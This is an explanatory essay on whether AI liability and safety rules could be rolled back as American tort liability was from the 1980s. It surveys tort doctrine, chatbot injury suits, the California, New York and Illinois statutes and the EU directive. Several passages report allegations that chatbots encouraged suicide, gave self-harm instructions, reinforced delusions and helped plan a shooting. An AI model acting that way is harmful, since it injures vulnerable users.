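# Could AI accountability rules be rolled back? Lessons from the tort reform movement

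## Accident law, its expansion and the tort reform movement

Between the 1960s and the early 1980s, American courts made it much easier for injured people to sue the companies, doctors and public bodies they blamed. From the mid-1980s, a coalition of businesses, insurers, doctors and local governments persuaded most state legislatures to reduce that liability. AI companies now face accountability rules too, which include liability law as it applies to harm from AI systems and statutes that impose safety, disclosure or audit duties. It is an open question whether these rules could also be rolled back.

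### How a tort suit works

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Most tort suits concern ordinary accidents. In 1996, car crashes accounted for 49 percent of the tort cases that reached a verdict in the state courts of 45 large counties, well ahead of injuries on someone else's premises and medical malpractice, according to *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a Congressional Budget Office primer (Beider and Elliott, 2003). Beider and Elliott estimate that about 95 percent of tort suits begin in state courts. Tort rules are also almost all state law, and judges made most of them case by case, as common law.

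The injured person, the plaintiff, usually hires a lawyer for a contingent fee, which is a percentage of the award, often starting at a third, as Shapo notes in *Tort Reform*. If the case fails, the lawyer gets no fee. Trials are rare. Only 3 percent of the tort cases that federal district courts closed in fiscal year 2000 were decided at trial. The great majority of disputes end in a settlement whose terms stay private, which is one reason good data on the system are scarce.

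A liability insurer usually pays the damages, not the person or firm that caused the harm. Drivers in most states must carry liability insurance, the standard homeowner's policy includes it, and small merchants typically buy it, as Sugarman (2000) describes in *A Century of Change in Personal Injury Law*. Without insurance, many suits would be pointless because a defendant with no assets can't pay a judgment. Baker, in *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation*, calls insurance a de facto element of tort liability for claims against all but the wealthiest defendants, and treats the policy limit as a de facto cap on damages. *The glaring gap in tort theory*, a law review article, argues that modern tort liability would look nothing like it does if liability insurance had never existed. If that is right, trouble in the insurance market should affect tort law, and this is roughly what happened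 in the mid-1970s and again in the mid-1980s.

Under a negligence standard, a defendant pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was, unless the victim's own behaviour contributed too much to the accident. Someone suing over a faulty machine must therefore show what the manufacturer did wrong in a negligence case, but only that a defect in the machine caused the injury in a strict liability case.

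When several parties share the blame for an accident, joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the whole award from any one of them. *The Causes and Effects of Liability Reform* (Campbell, Kessler and Shepherd, 1995) gives the example of one defendant who is 95 percent responsible and another who is 5 percent responsible. If the first has no money, the second must pay the whole award. Supporters of the rule argue that when one wrongdoer can't pay, another wrongdoer should bear the loss rather than the victim. Opponents call it the "deep pockets" rule and say it encourages weak suits against anyone who is rich.

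Courts can award three kinds of damages. Economic damages cover medical bills and lost wages. Noneconomic damages cover pain, grief and similar losses that have no market price. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant. Elliott (2004) also sets out an economic argument for punitive damages in *The Effects of Tort Reform*, another Congressional Budget Office paper. Suppose a company's product causes five injuries of $100,000 each, but only one is ever discovered. Ordinary damages would cost the company $100,000 for $500,000 of harm. Punitive damages of four times that amount would raise the total to $500,000 and increase the company's incentive to make the product safer. Elliott adds that a jury will choose the right multiple only by coincidence.

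The collateral source rule keeps the jury from hearing that the plaintiff's own insurance, or another source, has already paid part of the loss. The defendant owes the hospital bill even if a health insurer has paid it. Either the plaintiff then recovers twice or the insurer gets its money back, depending on the insurance contract and the law.

### The expansion of liability, 1963 to the early 1980s

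At the start of the twentieth century, a person hurt by a defective product could sue the manufacturer only if he had bought it directly from the manufacturer. The rule came from an 1842 English case about a postal worker and a faulty carriage, and it made less sense as more people bought factory goods from shops. New York's highest court dropped it for negligently made products in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), and other states followed, some slowly.

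The bigger change started when *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (Traynor, 1963) made manufacturers in California strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined power saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later, while he was using it in his home workshop, a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and hit him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which appealed, arguing that he had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give the notice that sales law required for a breach of warranty. Traynor wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the notice rule did not apply because the manufacturer's liability did not rest on a contract. A company that sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects is strictly liable when a defect injures someone.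 The aim was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries rather than "the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves."

Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of legal scholars, judges and lawyers, put strict liability for defective products into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Restatements summarize the common law, and courts rely on them heavily even though they aren't binding. William Prosser, who led the drafting, was convinced that Greenman would soon be the general rule and that a Restatement without it would be out of date when it was published. Traynor joined the committee. Drake's *Tort Reform and American Political Economy* counts about 39 states that had adopted some form of strict product liability by the early 1970s, and 45 by 1986.

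Drake calls this a revolution, but Sugarman doubts that strict liability ever took much hold. He argues that by 2000 it applied mostly to manufacturing defects, where the victim could usually have won in negligence anyway. Greenman was such a victim, since his experts testified that the Shopsmith's set screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. Schwartz and Silverman (2016), in *The Case in Favor of Civil Justice Reform*, complain that some courts stretched strict liability from defects in individual items, such as a mouse in a bottle, to product designs and warning labels. Both accounts can be true if courts expanded the doctrine and later narrowed it.

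According to Sugarman, the lasting change was in negligence law. Judges threw out rules that had exempted whole classes of defendants from any duty of care, and they recognized new duties. Carmakers had to make vehicles reasonably safe in a crash, doctors had to tell patients about the risks of a treatment, and businesses had to protect customers from foreseeable assaults on their premises. On this reading, the courts kept fault as the basis of liability but excused fewer defendants who were at fault.

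The victim's own carelessness also came to matter less. Under the old doctrine of contributory negligence, a plaintiff who was at all careless recovered nothing. Comparative fault reduces the award in proportion, so a plaintiff who was 15 percent to blame still collects 85 percent of the damages. Florida's high court made the switch in *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973). The Supreme Court of California did the same in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), holding that a section of the state's Civil Code that supposedly fixed the older rule did not prevent judges from changing it.

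Awards grew as well. Schwartz and Silverman trace the rise in noneconomic damages to plaintiffs' lawyers of the 1950s such as Melvin Belli, who used graphic pictures to move juries. They date the loosening of punitive damages to the late 1960s, when courts that had once required deliberate harm began to allow them for recklessness and even gross negligence. Both are partners in a law firm's public policy group and write as advocates of cutting liability. But Sugarman, who is writing as a historian rather than an advocate, agrees that payments for pain and suffering are far larger than in 1900, even after inflation. The Hoover Institution cites a RAND study of San Francisco County, where total tort awards rose by between 83 and 1,760 percent in real terms from 1960 to 1979, depending on the type of case. The study covers only one county, and the range is too wide to show much about the typical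 plaintiff. According to Beider and Elliott, defenders of the system reply that large punitive awards are rare and that judges often reduce them before anyone pays.

Judges made most of these changes, but legislatures made some. Sugarman says that legislatures usually abolished contributory negligence by statute, although Campbell and colleagues found that courts often abolished it too. In the 1960s and 1970s, states also passed consumer protection laws with a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under a statute themselves instead of waiting for officials to enforce it. But judges created the core of the expansion, especially in product liability. This left it vulnerable, because a legislature can override a common-law rule with an ordinary bill, and no legislator had to repudiate an earlier vote to do so. The parallel with AI is loose here, since some of the rules that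 bind AI companies are statutes.

### The reversal in outline

The first laws to reduce tort liability covered only medical malpractice. Many states passed them in 1975 and 1976, after doctors complained that excessive judgments had driven up their insurance rates. California's Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act of 1975, which became the model for later laws, capped noneconomic damages in medical negligence cases at $250,000.

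The general wave of tort reform ran from about 1985 to 1988, during a crisis in the cost and availability of liability insurance, and this time manufacturers and other businesses joined the doctors. Beider and Elliott count 41 new state laws in 1986. Elliott counts five states that restricted joint and several liability in 1985 and another 24 that did so in the next two years. Eighteen states changed the collateral source rule in the same two years. According to Hubbard's *The Nature and Impact of the "Tort Reform" Movement* (2006), the movement changed in this decade from a string of improvised responses to insurance crises into a permanent campaign.

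The tort reform movement slowed after that but kept going. Forty-two states had some limit on joint and several liability by 2004. Congress, which mostly stayed out of tort law, passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994 to protect the makers of older small planes. A new malpractice campaign followed in the 2000s, and 31 state legislatures passed some form of malpractice measure in the first half of 2005, according to Bogus's *Introduction* to a symposium on the subject (2008). Congress also gave gun manufacturers and dealers a liability shield, a provision that protects a company from being sued. In the 2020s the ride-hailing company Uber has put tens of millions of dollars into state ballot initiatives and bills, according to *Arguing Class Actions*, a column by the plaintiffs' law firm DiCello Levitt, which has a stake in the matter.

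Four kinds of law make up most of the reversal. The state counts are Elliott's and cover laws passed from 1986 to 2003, using a list kept by the American Tort Reform Association, the movement's main lobby group:

- Limits on joint and several liability (38 states) usually make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, though many apply only to certain torts or to defendants below a set share of the blame.
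- Changes to the collateral source rule (25 states) let the jury hear about payments from other sources, or subtract them from the award.
- Caps on noneconomic damages (23 states) set a maximum of between $250,000 and $750,000, and more than half of them apply to medical malpractice.
- Limits on punitive damages (34 states) range from outright bans to fixed dollar caps and multiples of the compensatory award.

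States differed widely. Colorado adopted versions of all four reforms and capped total damages at $1 million, while Delaware passed no tort reform between 1986 and 2004.

All four of these laws changed how much a successful plaintiff could collect and from whom, but left the standard of liability alone. As far as these laws go, a manufacturer that was strictly liable for a defect in 1984 was still strictly liable in 1990. In theory, the laws also reduce the number of suits, because a lawyer on a contingent fee has less reason to take a doubtful case when the possible award is smaller.

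### A disputed name

"Tort reform" is the movement's own name for these laws. The earliest use Bogus knows of is in a 1974 student article in the *UCLA Law Review*, where it had the opposite meaning. The article praised Traynor and his court for widening liability. People still occasionally used the phrase in that sense for nearly a decade, until opponents of wider liability adopted it.

Opponents reject the word "reform". Bogus calls the proposals regressive and titled his symposium "Genuine Tort Reform" to make the point. Shapo notes that claimants' lawyers like to say "tort deform". Daniels and Martin (2025), in *The Rule of Law is Fragile*, object to the movement's rhetoric, which they say portrays the civil courts as a dystopia and so undermines both their legitimacy and people's access to them. Schwartz and Silverman prefer "civil justice reform", and describe it as an effort to restore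 balance where courts had gone too far. "Tort reform" is now the usual label, and using it does not imply that the laws were an improvement.

### Rollback and durability

A rollback is any loss of a rule's force. Repeal is the obvious form, but a rule can lose its force in at least five other ways:

- Repeal removes the rule outright, as when seven states banned joint and several liability for all damages.
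- Replacement puts a different scheme in its place, as when workers' compensation took over from negligence suits against employers in the early twentieth century.
- Delay moves the date on which the rule starts to bind, as when a legislature gives companies another year before an audit duty begins.
- Narrowing keeps the rule but shrinks its reach or its cost, as California's cap did for malpractice awards.
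- Preemption overrides state law with federal law, as the 1994 aviation act did for crashes of small planes more than 18 years old and not in scheduled service.
- Non-enforcement leaves the text untouched while nobody applies it, as when the only agency with power to enforce a disclosure law never brings a case.

The examples of delay and non-enforcement are hypothetical because both are mainly problems for statutes. A court's new liability rule usually has no start date that lobbyists could postpone, and injured people enforce it themselves by suing. A safety statute that only officials can enforce can be delayed or left unenforced, which is why a private right of action matters so much to both the drafters and the opponents of safety statutes.

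Durability is how long a rule keeps its legal force and practical effect after enactment. The term applies to cutbacks as well as to the rules they cut. Elliott found that 18 of the 23 states that passed caps on noneconomic damages from 1986 on still had them in 2004; courts had held the other five states' caps unconstitutional. A rule's practical effect can also change without a vote while its legal force stays the same. For example, a cap fixed at $250,000 gets tighter every year that prices rise.

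## The AI liability and safety rules in force in December 2026

American judges are applying ordinary tort law to AI systems case by case, and injured people enforce it by suing. State legislatures have added AI safety statutes, mostly since 2025, and have left most of the enforcement to officials. The European Union's legislature has written a liability rule that injured people will enforce in court. Who made a rule matters for rollback because a company that dislikes the rule has to persuade whoever made it or someone who can override them.

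### Negligence claims against AI developers

A person who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates. None of this is specific to AI, so people could sue chatbot makers without waiting for a new statute. The developer of a consumer chatbot is usually also its deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. But if a clinic buys a model from a developer to answer patients' questions, the clinic is the deployer and can be negligent in its own right.

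Developers have mostly contested duty and causation. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later dispute over free speech, the widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

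Causation is the main dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued in 2025. They say ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards, made him emotionally dependent on it, and gave him instructions for killing himself. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI disputes what caused his death and cites problems he already had. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times. A jury could believe all of this and still find OpenAI negligent if it thought a careful company would have ended the conversations.

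Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

### Product liability and the question of what a product is

Strict product liability would spare the plaintiff from proving carelessness, but it applies only to products, and a chatbot doesn't clearly qualify as one. Users type into a service and get text back rather than buying a physical object, and American courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a text as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for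 the book's contents. The court suggested in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must show that it was defective. A manufacturing defect, like the mouse in the bottle, is easy to show, but AI plaintiffs usually allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. California courts let a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The second test usually involves comparing the product with a safer design that the maker could have chosen.

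The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that these tests fit language models poorly. A lathe with weak set screws has the same defect every time it is used, whereas a chatbot can answer a question safely one day and dangerously the next. No engineer chose either answer, and a change in training that removes the dangerous one may affect thousands of others. Plaintiffs can more easily challenge design choices that somebody clearly made, such as whether the app checks ages or ends a conversation about suicide.

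### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on these questions came from a federal court in Florida on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk with chatbots that play characters, and the main chatbot in the case was based on *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, Setzer became obsessed with it and sent the chatbots many messages about suicide.

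Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. It mainly argued that the suit attacked speech, like the failed suits that had blamed music, films and video games for deaths. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces this argument. The company also argued that Garcia had not identified any legal duty, and that product liability does not cover services or intangible ideas. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports a narrower version of the product liability argument, that the app was software and not a tangible good.

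Conway rejected most of this. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let others proceed, including wrongful death and a claim under Florida's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). For product liability, she treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect lies in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. A complaint about missing age checks concerns design, while a complaint that a character said something cruel looks more like the mushroom book case. The hard cases lie in between, because a language model's design produces its words.

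Conway also let Garcia's claims against Google continue. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) concludes from this that product liability can extend to the supplier of an app's underlying technology as well as the company whose name is on the app. If other courts agree, a developer that licenses its model to hundreds of smaller firms could face suits over their apps as well as its own.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death, and she did not rule out a free-speech defence. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, which leaves room for a different answer on a fuller record. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech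 advocacy group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

The ruling is also weak precedent. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and since Conway was applying Florida law, the Florida Supreme Court or the state legislature could settle the product question differently. Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that an early win like this might give plaintiffs false hope, but he also raised the opposite possibility, that their lawyers would overwhelm and destroy the AI industry.

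Even a ruling that binds nobody has effects, though. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) observes that courts now tend to ask whether a particular feature works like a component or safety mechanism that product liability law already covers, so plaintiffs don't have to show that software in general is a product. A defendant that eventually wins on the law might still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments long before trial, which gives it a reason to settle.

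### Settlements and rulings since Garcia

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). At the same time, the companies agreed to settle similar suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers do not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlement presumably helped the families, but it removed the most obvious chance for an appeals court to approve or reject Conway's reasoning.

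Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links the company's troubles to weak revenue as well as the lawsuits. When an app maker has no money, the claim against its supplier may be the only one worth bringing. Joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the full damages from any one liable defendant, was meant for this situation, but Florida abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006. A Florida plaintiff who proves that a bankrupt app maker was 90 percent to blame and its wealthy supplier 10 percent may collect only the supplier's 10 percent. AI developers already benefit, then, from tort reforms that states passed for other industries.

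The largest group of chatbot injury cases is now in San Francisco. In February 2026 the Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together a dozen suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused challenges to the complaints. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By August the court had got as far as choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Because one court is handling all these cases, its eventual ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product will matter far more than a ruling in a single suit.

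OpenAI also asked a federal court to halt a separate wrongful death suit and wait for an overlapping case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because what a company should have warned about depends on the risks it knew of, and these may differ for users who harm themselves and users who harm others. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes him saying that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law." The ruling didn't decide who should win, but it means that OpenAI has to defend similar claims in state and federal court at once.

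The nearest thing to a trial result comes from social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a woman who had used their apps compulsively as a small child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jury never considered product liability, because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* criticizes that decision and notes that other California courts have ruled differently. The verdict suggests that a jury could find AI developers negligent even if a court decides that their systems are not products.

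Courts have also reached different results in defamation suits over false statements by AI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial after ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to a federal lawsuit, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reported. In July 2026 a court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The two rulings don't conflict directly, since Walters lost after the evidence had been gathered and Starbuck has only won the right to continue his case.

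None of these chatbot rulings followed a trial. The court-made law on AI is newer and less developed than product liability law was just before tort reform. It could still expand enough that businesses would organize against it, or higher courts could cut it back before any legislature gets involved.

### Older consumer laws in the hands of state officials

State attorneys general have been using statutes that long predate chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as deception, because the company allegedly claimed its products were safe without good grounds. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June. Texas has since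 sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A deception claim avoids the argument over products. The state has to show that the company's public statements were misleading. The evidence the attorneys general cite includes OpenAI's pledge to devote a larger share of computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. Safety promises can therefore create liability even when no law required the company to make them.

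### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

The statutes written for AI mostly target a different kind of harm. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, dealt with disasters such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against such harms, include a way to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. If a violation led to death, injury or certain other harms, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

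Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

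- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

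SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue over retaliation. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The law does not give members of the public a right to sue if an AI system injures them.

SB 53 leaves out the general duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in September 2025. The law mainly requires companies to have a safety plan, publish it and follow it, and each company largely decides how demanding its plan is.

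The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out the harms in the lawsuits. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below those thresholds, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still lose every case in San Francisco.

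California has one AI statute aimed at the harms in those cases. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for handling talk of suicide and to remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue to recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### New York's RAISE Act

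In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was stricter than California's SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and made most of the text similar to SB 53.

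The act, as amended, covers large developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds. They must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general brings enforcement cases, and individuals can't sue. The act is law in December 2026 but doesn't bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

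Before enacting their bills, both states removed a rule about which models a company may release but kept the disclosure rules. In a sense, this was already a rollback. The tort reform movement had to undo liability rules that courts had already established, whereas the AI industry could bargain over the text before it became law.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois adopted one of the duties that California dropped. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An outside auditor can discover that a company is not following its own safety plan, which readers of the published plan usually can't.

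California legislated on AI again that September, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Rules like these would matter even more if California later made audits compulsory across the industry, because an audit requirement does little if developers can hire anyone they like.

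SB 813 was more controversial in its 2025 drafts, which offered developers a conditional liability shield in return for certification. If a certified system injured someone or damaged their property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. Supporters saw this as a way to get companies to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. The obvious objection is that the injured person would bear the loss from a mistake by a certifier they did not choose. StateScoop's summary of the signed law, which draws on the governor's office, describes the assessment framework and does not mention any protection from suits.

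The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for disclosure as a way to prevent disasters, but disclosure does not compensate people who are injured. Apart from SB 243 and the older consumer laws, an American injured by an AI system depends almost entirely on judge-made tort law.

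The disclosure laws may still help such people indirectly. A published framework records what the company knew and what it promised to do. A plaintiff could cite it to show that a risk was foreseeable, and an attorney general could compare it with what the company did. This gives companies some reason to write cautious frameworks, although a vague framework would also be less useful to regulators.

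### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is strictly liable for defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Products that went on the market before that date stay under the old directive of 1985.

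The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. National law decides whether victims also get compensation for pain and similar losses. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the product's importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU, and victims can't sign these rights away by contract. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors developed and supplied it outside a commercial activity.

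Other provisions address the fact that software can change after it is sold. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, but this defense is unavailable if the defect came from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

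Victims get the most help with proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states have some freedom to limit that defence.

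The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive would cover a chatbot that gave the same advice, because it is software, but the developer could argue that the complaint is really about information. European courts may draw much the same line between design and content that Conway drew in Florida.

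The directive is harder to undo than an American court ruling. Member states can't adopt weaker or stronger rules on the points it covers unless the directive allows it, so a company can't lobby national governments one by one for exceptions, as tort reformers did with state legislatures. The European Commission would have to propose a change, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, would have to agree to it.

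| Rule | Who made it | Who enforces it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability for AI harms | Courts, mostly under state law | Injured people | Higher courts, state legislatures, Congress |
| State consumer protection laws | State legislatures | Attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | State legislatures, Congress |
| SB 53 (California) | State legislature | Attorney general | State legislature, state voters, Congress |
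| SB 243 (California) | State legislature | Injured people | State legislature, state voters, Congress |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | State legislature | The state, through standards and a registry for auditors | State legislature, state voters, Congress |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | State legislature | Attorney general, with an oversight office | State legislature, Congress |
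| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | State legislature | Independent auditors check compliance each year | State legislature, Congress |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | European Parliament and Council | Injured people, in national courts | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |

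## Three views on whether the reversal could repeat

Whether AI rules could be cut back as tort liability was depends partly on why American legislatures reduced that liability, and people who have studied the episode disagree about the reason. Some think legislatures acted because businesses and insurers ran a long campaign to protect themselves. Others think courts had gone too far and legislatures corrected them. A third group thinks the reversal was too limited, and AI rules are too different, for the comparison to be very informative.

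### The campaign view

On the campaign view, tort reform was an organised effort by likely defendants to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Daniels and Martin hold it, and so do the political scientists William Haltom and Michael McCann, whose book *Distorting the Law* came out in 2004. They restate their case in Haltom and McCann (2021), *When might claims of “too much litigation” be other than political sloganeering?* Extended to AI, the argument runs like this:

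1. Liability rules decide who pays for injuries, so they set "have-mores", who fear lawsuits, against "have-lesses", who may need to bring them.
2. Companies that fear lawsuits know who they are and can organise in advance. Most victims don't know they will be victims until they are hurt.
3. The reformers wanted limits on liability first and then went looking for a crisis to justify them.
4. They persuaded the public that lawsuits were out of control and that everyone was paying for them. Their opponents had better evidence but far less money and organisation.
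5. AI companies are rich and few, and the people their systems may injure are scattered, so the companies can do the same to AI rules.

The last step is a reconstruction, because Haltom and McCann, like Daniels and Martin, write about tort reform and do not apply the argument to AI.

Daniels and Martin describe tort reform as "solutions seeking problems", an idea they take from John Kingdon's work on how Congress sets its agenda. Their best evidence is that in 1953, ten years before *Greenman*, a group of insurance companies ran magazine advertisements aimed at future jurors. One showed a woman at a grocery checkout, shocked to discover that she was paying for excessive jury awards. Strict product liability barely existed then, so it can't have provoked that complaint. But the insurers may have been reacting to larger awards for pain and suffering. Schwartz and Silverman cite a count of 53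 verdicts of $100,000 or more in nine months of 1957.

Lester Brickman, a law professor who supports tort reform and whose book the Manhattan Institute promotes, wrote that most tort reforms will keep out of court some people who would have won at trial. He called curtailing litigation "precisely the purpose" of these reforms.

Haltom and McCann's claim that scholars refuted the reformers' figures is less certain. They cite research from around 1980 which found that injured Americans seldom sued or even called a lawyer. However, in the review *Two Recent Books Weigh In*, the Washington lawyer Herrington (2005) points out that Haltom and McCann declare the idea of a litigation crisis refuted in *Distorting the Law* while admitting that the data give "few clear answers." Herrington also thinks the number of lawsuits is the wrong thing to count, since the dispute is about how many had no merit.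 This is a fair criticism. Haltom and McCann themselves rely on a 1992 review by Michael Saks which found that nobody had comprehensive data on the tort system. That gap should have made both sides more cautious, though only the reformers were asking legislatures to act on the numbers.

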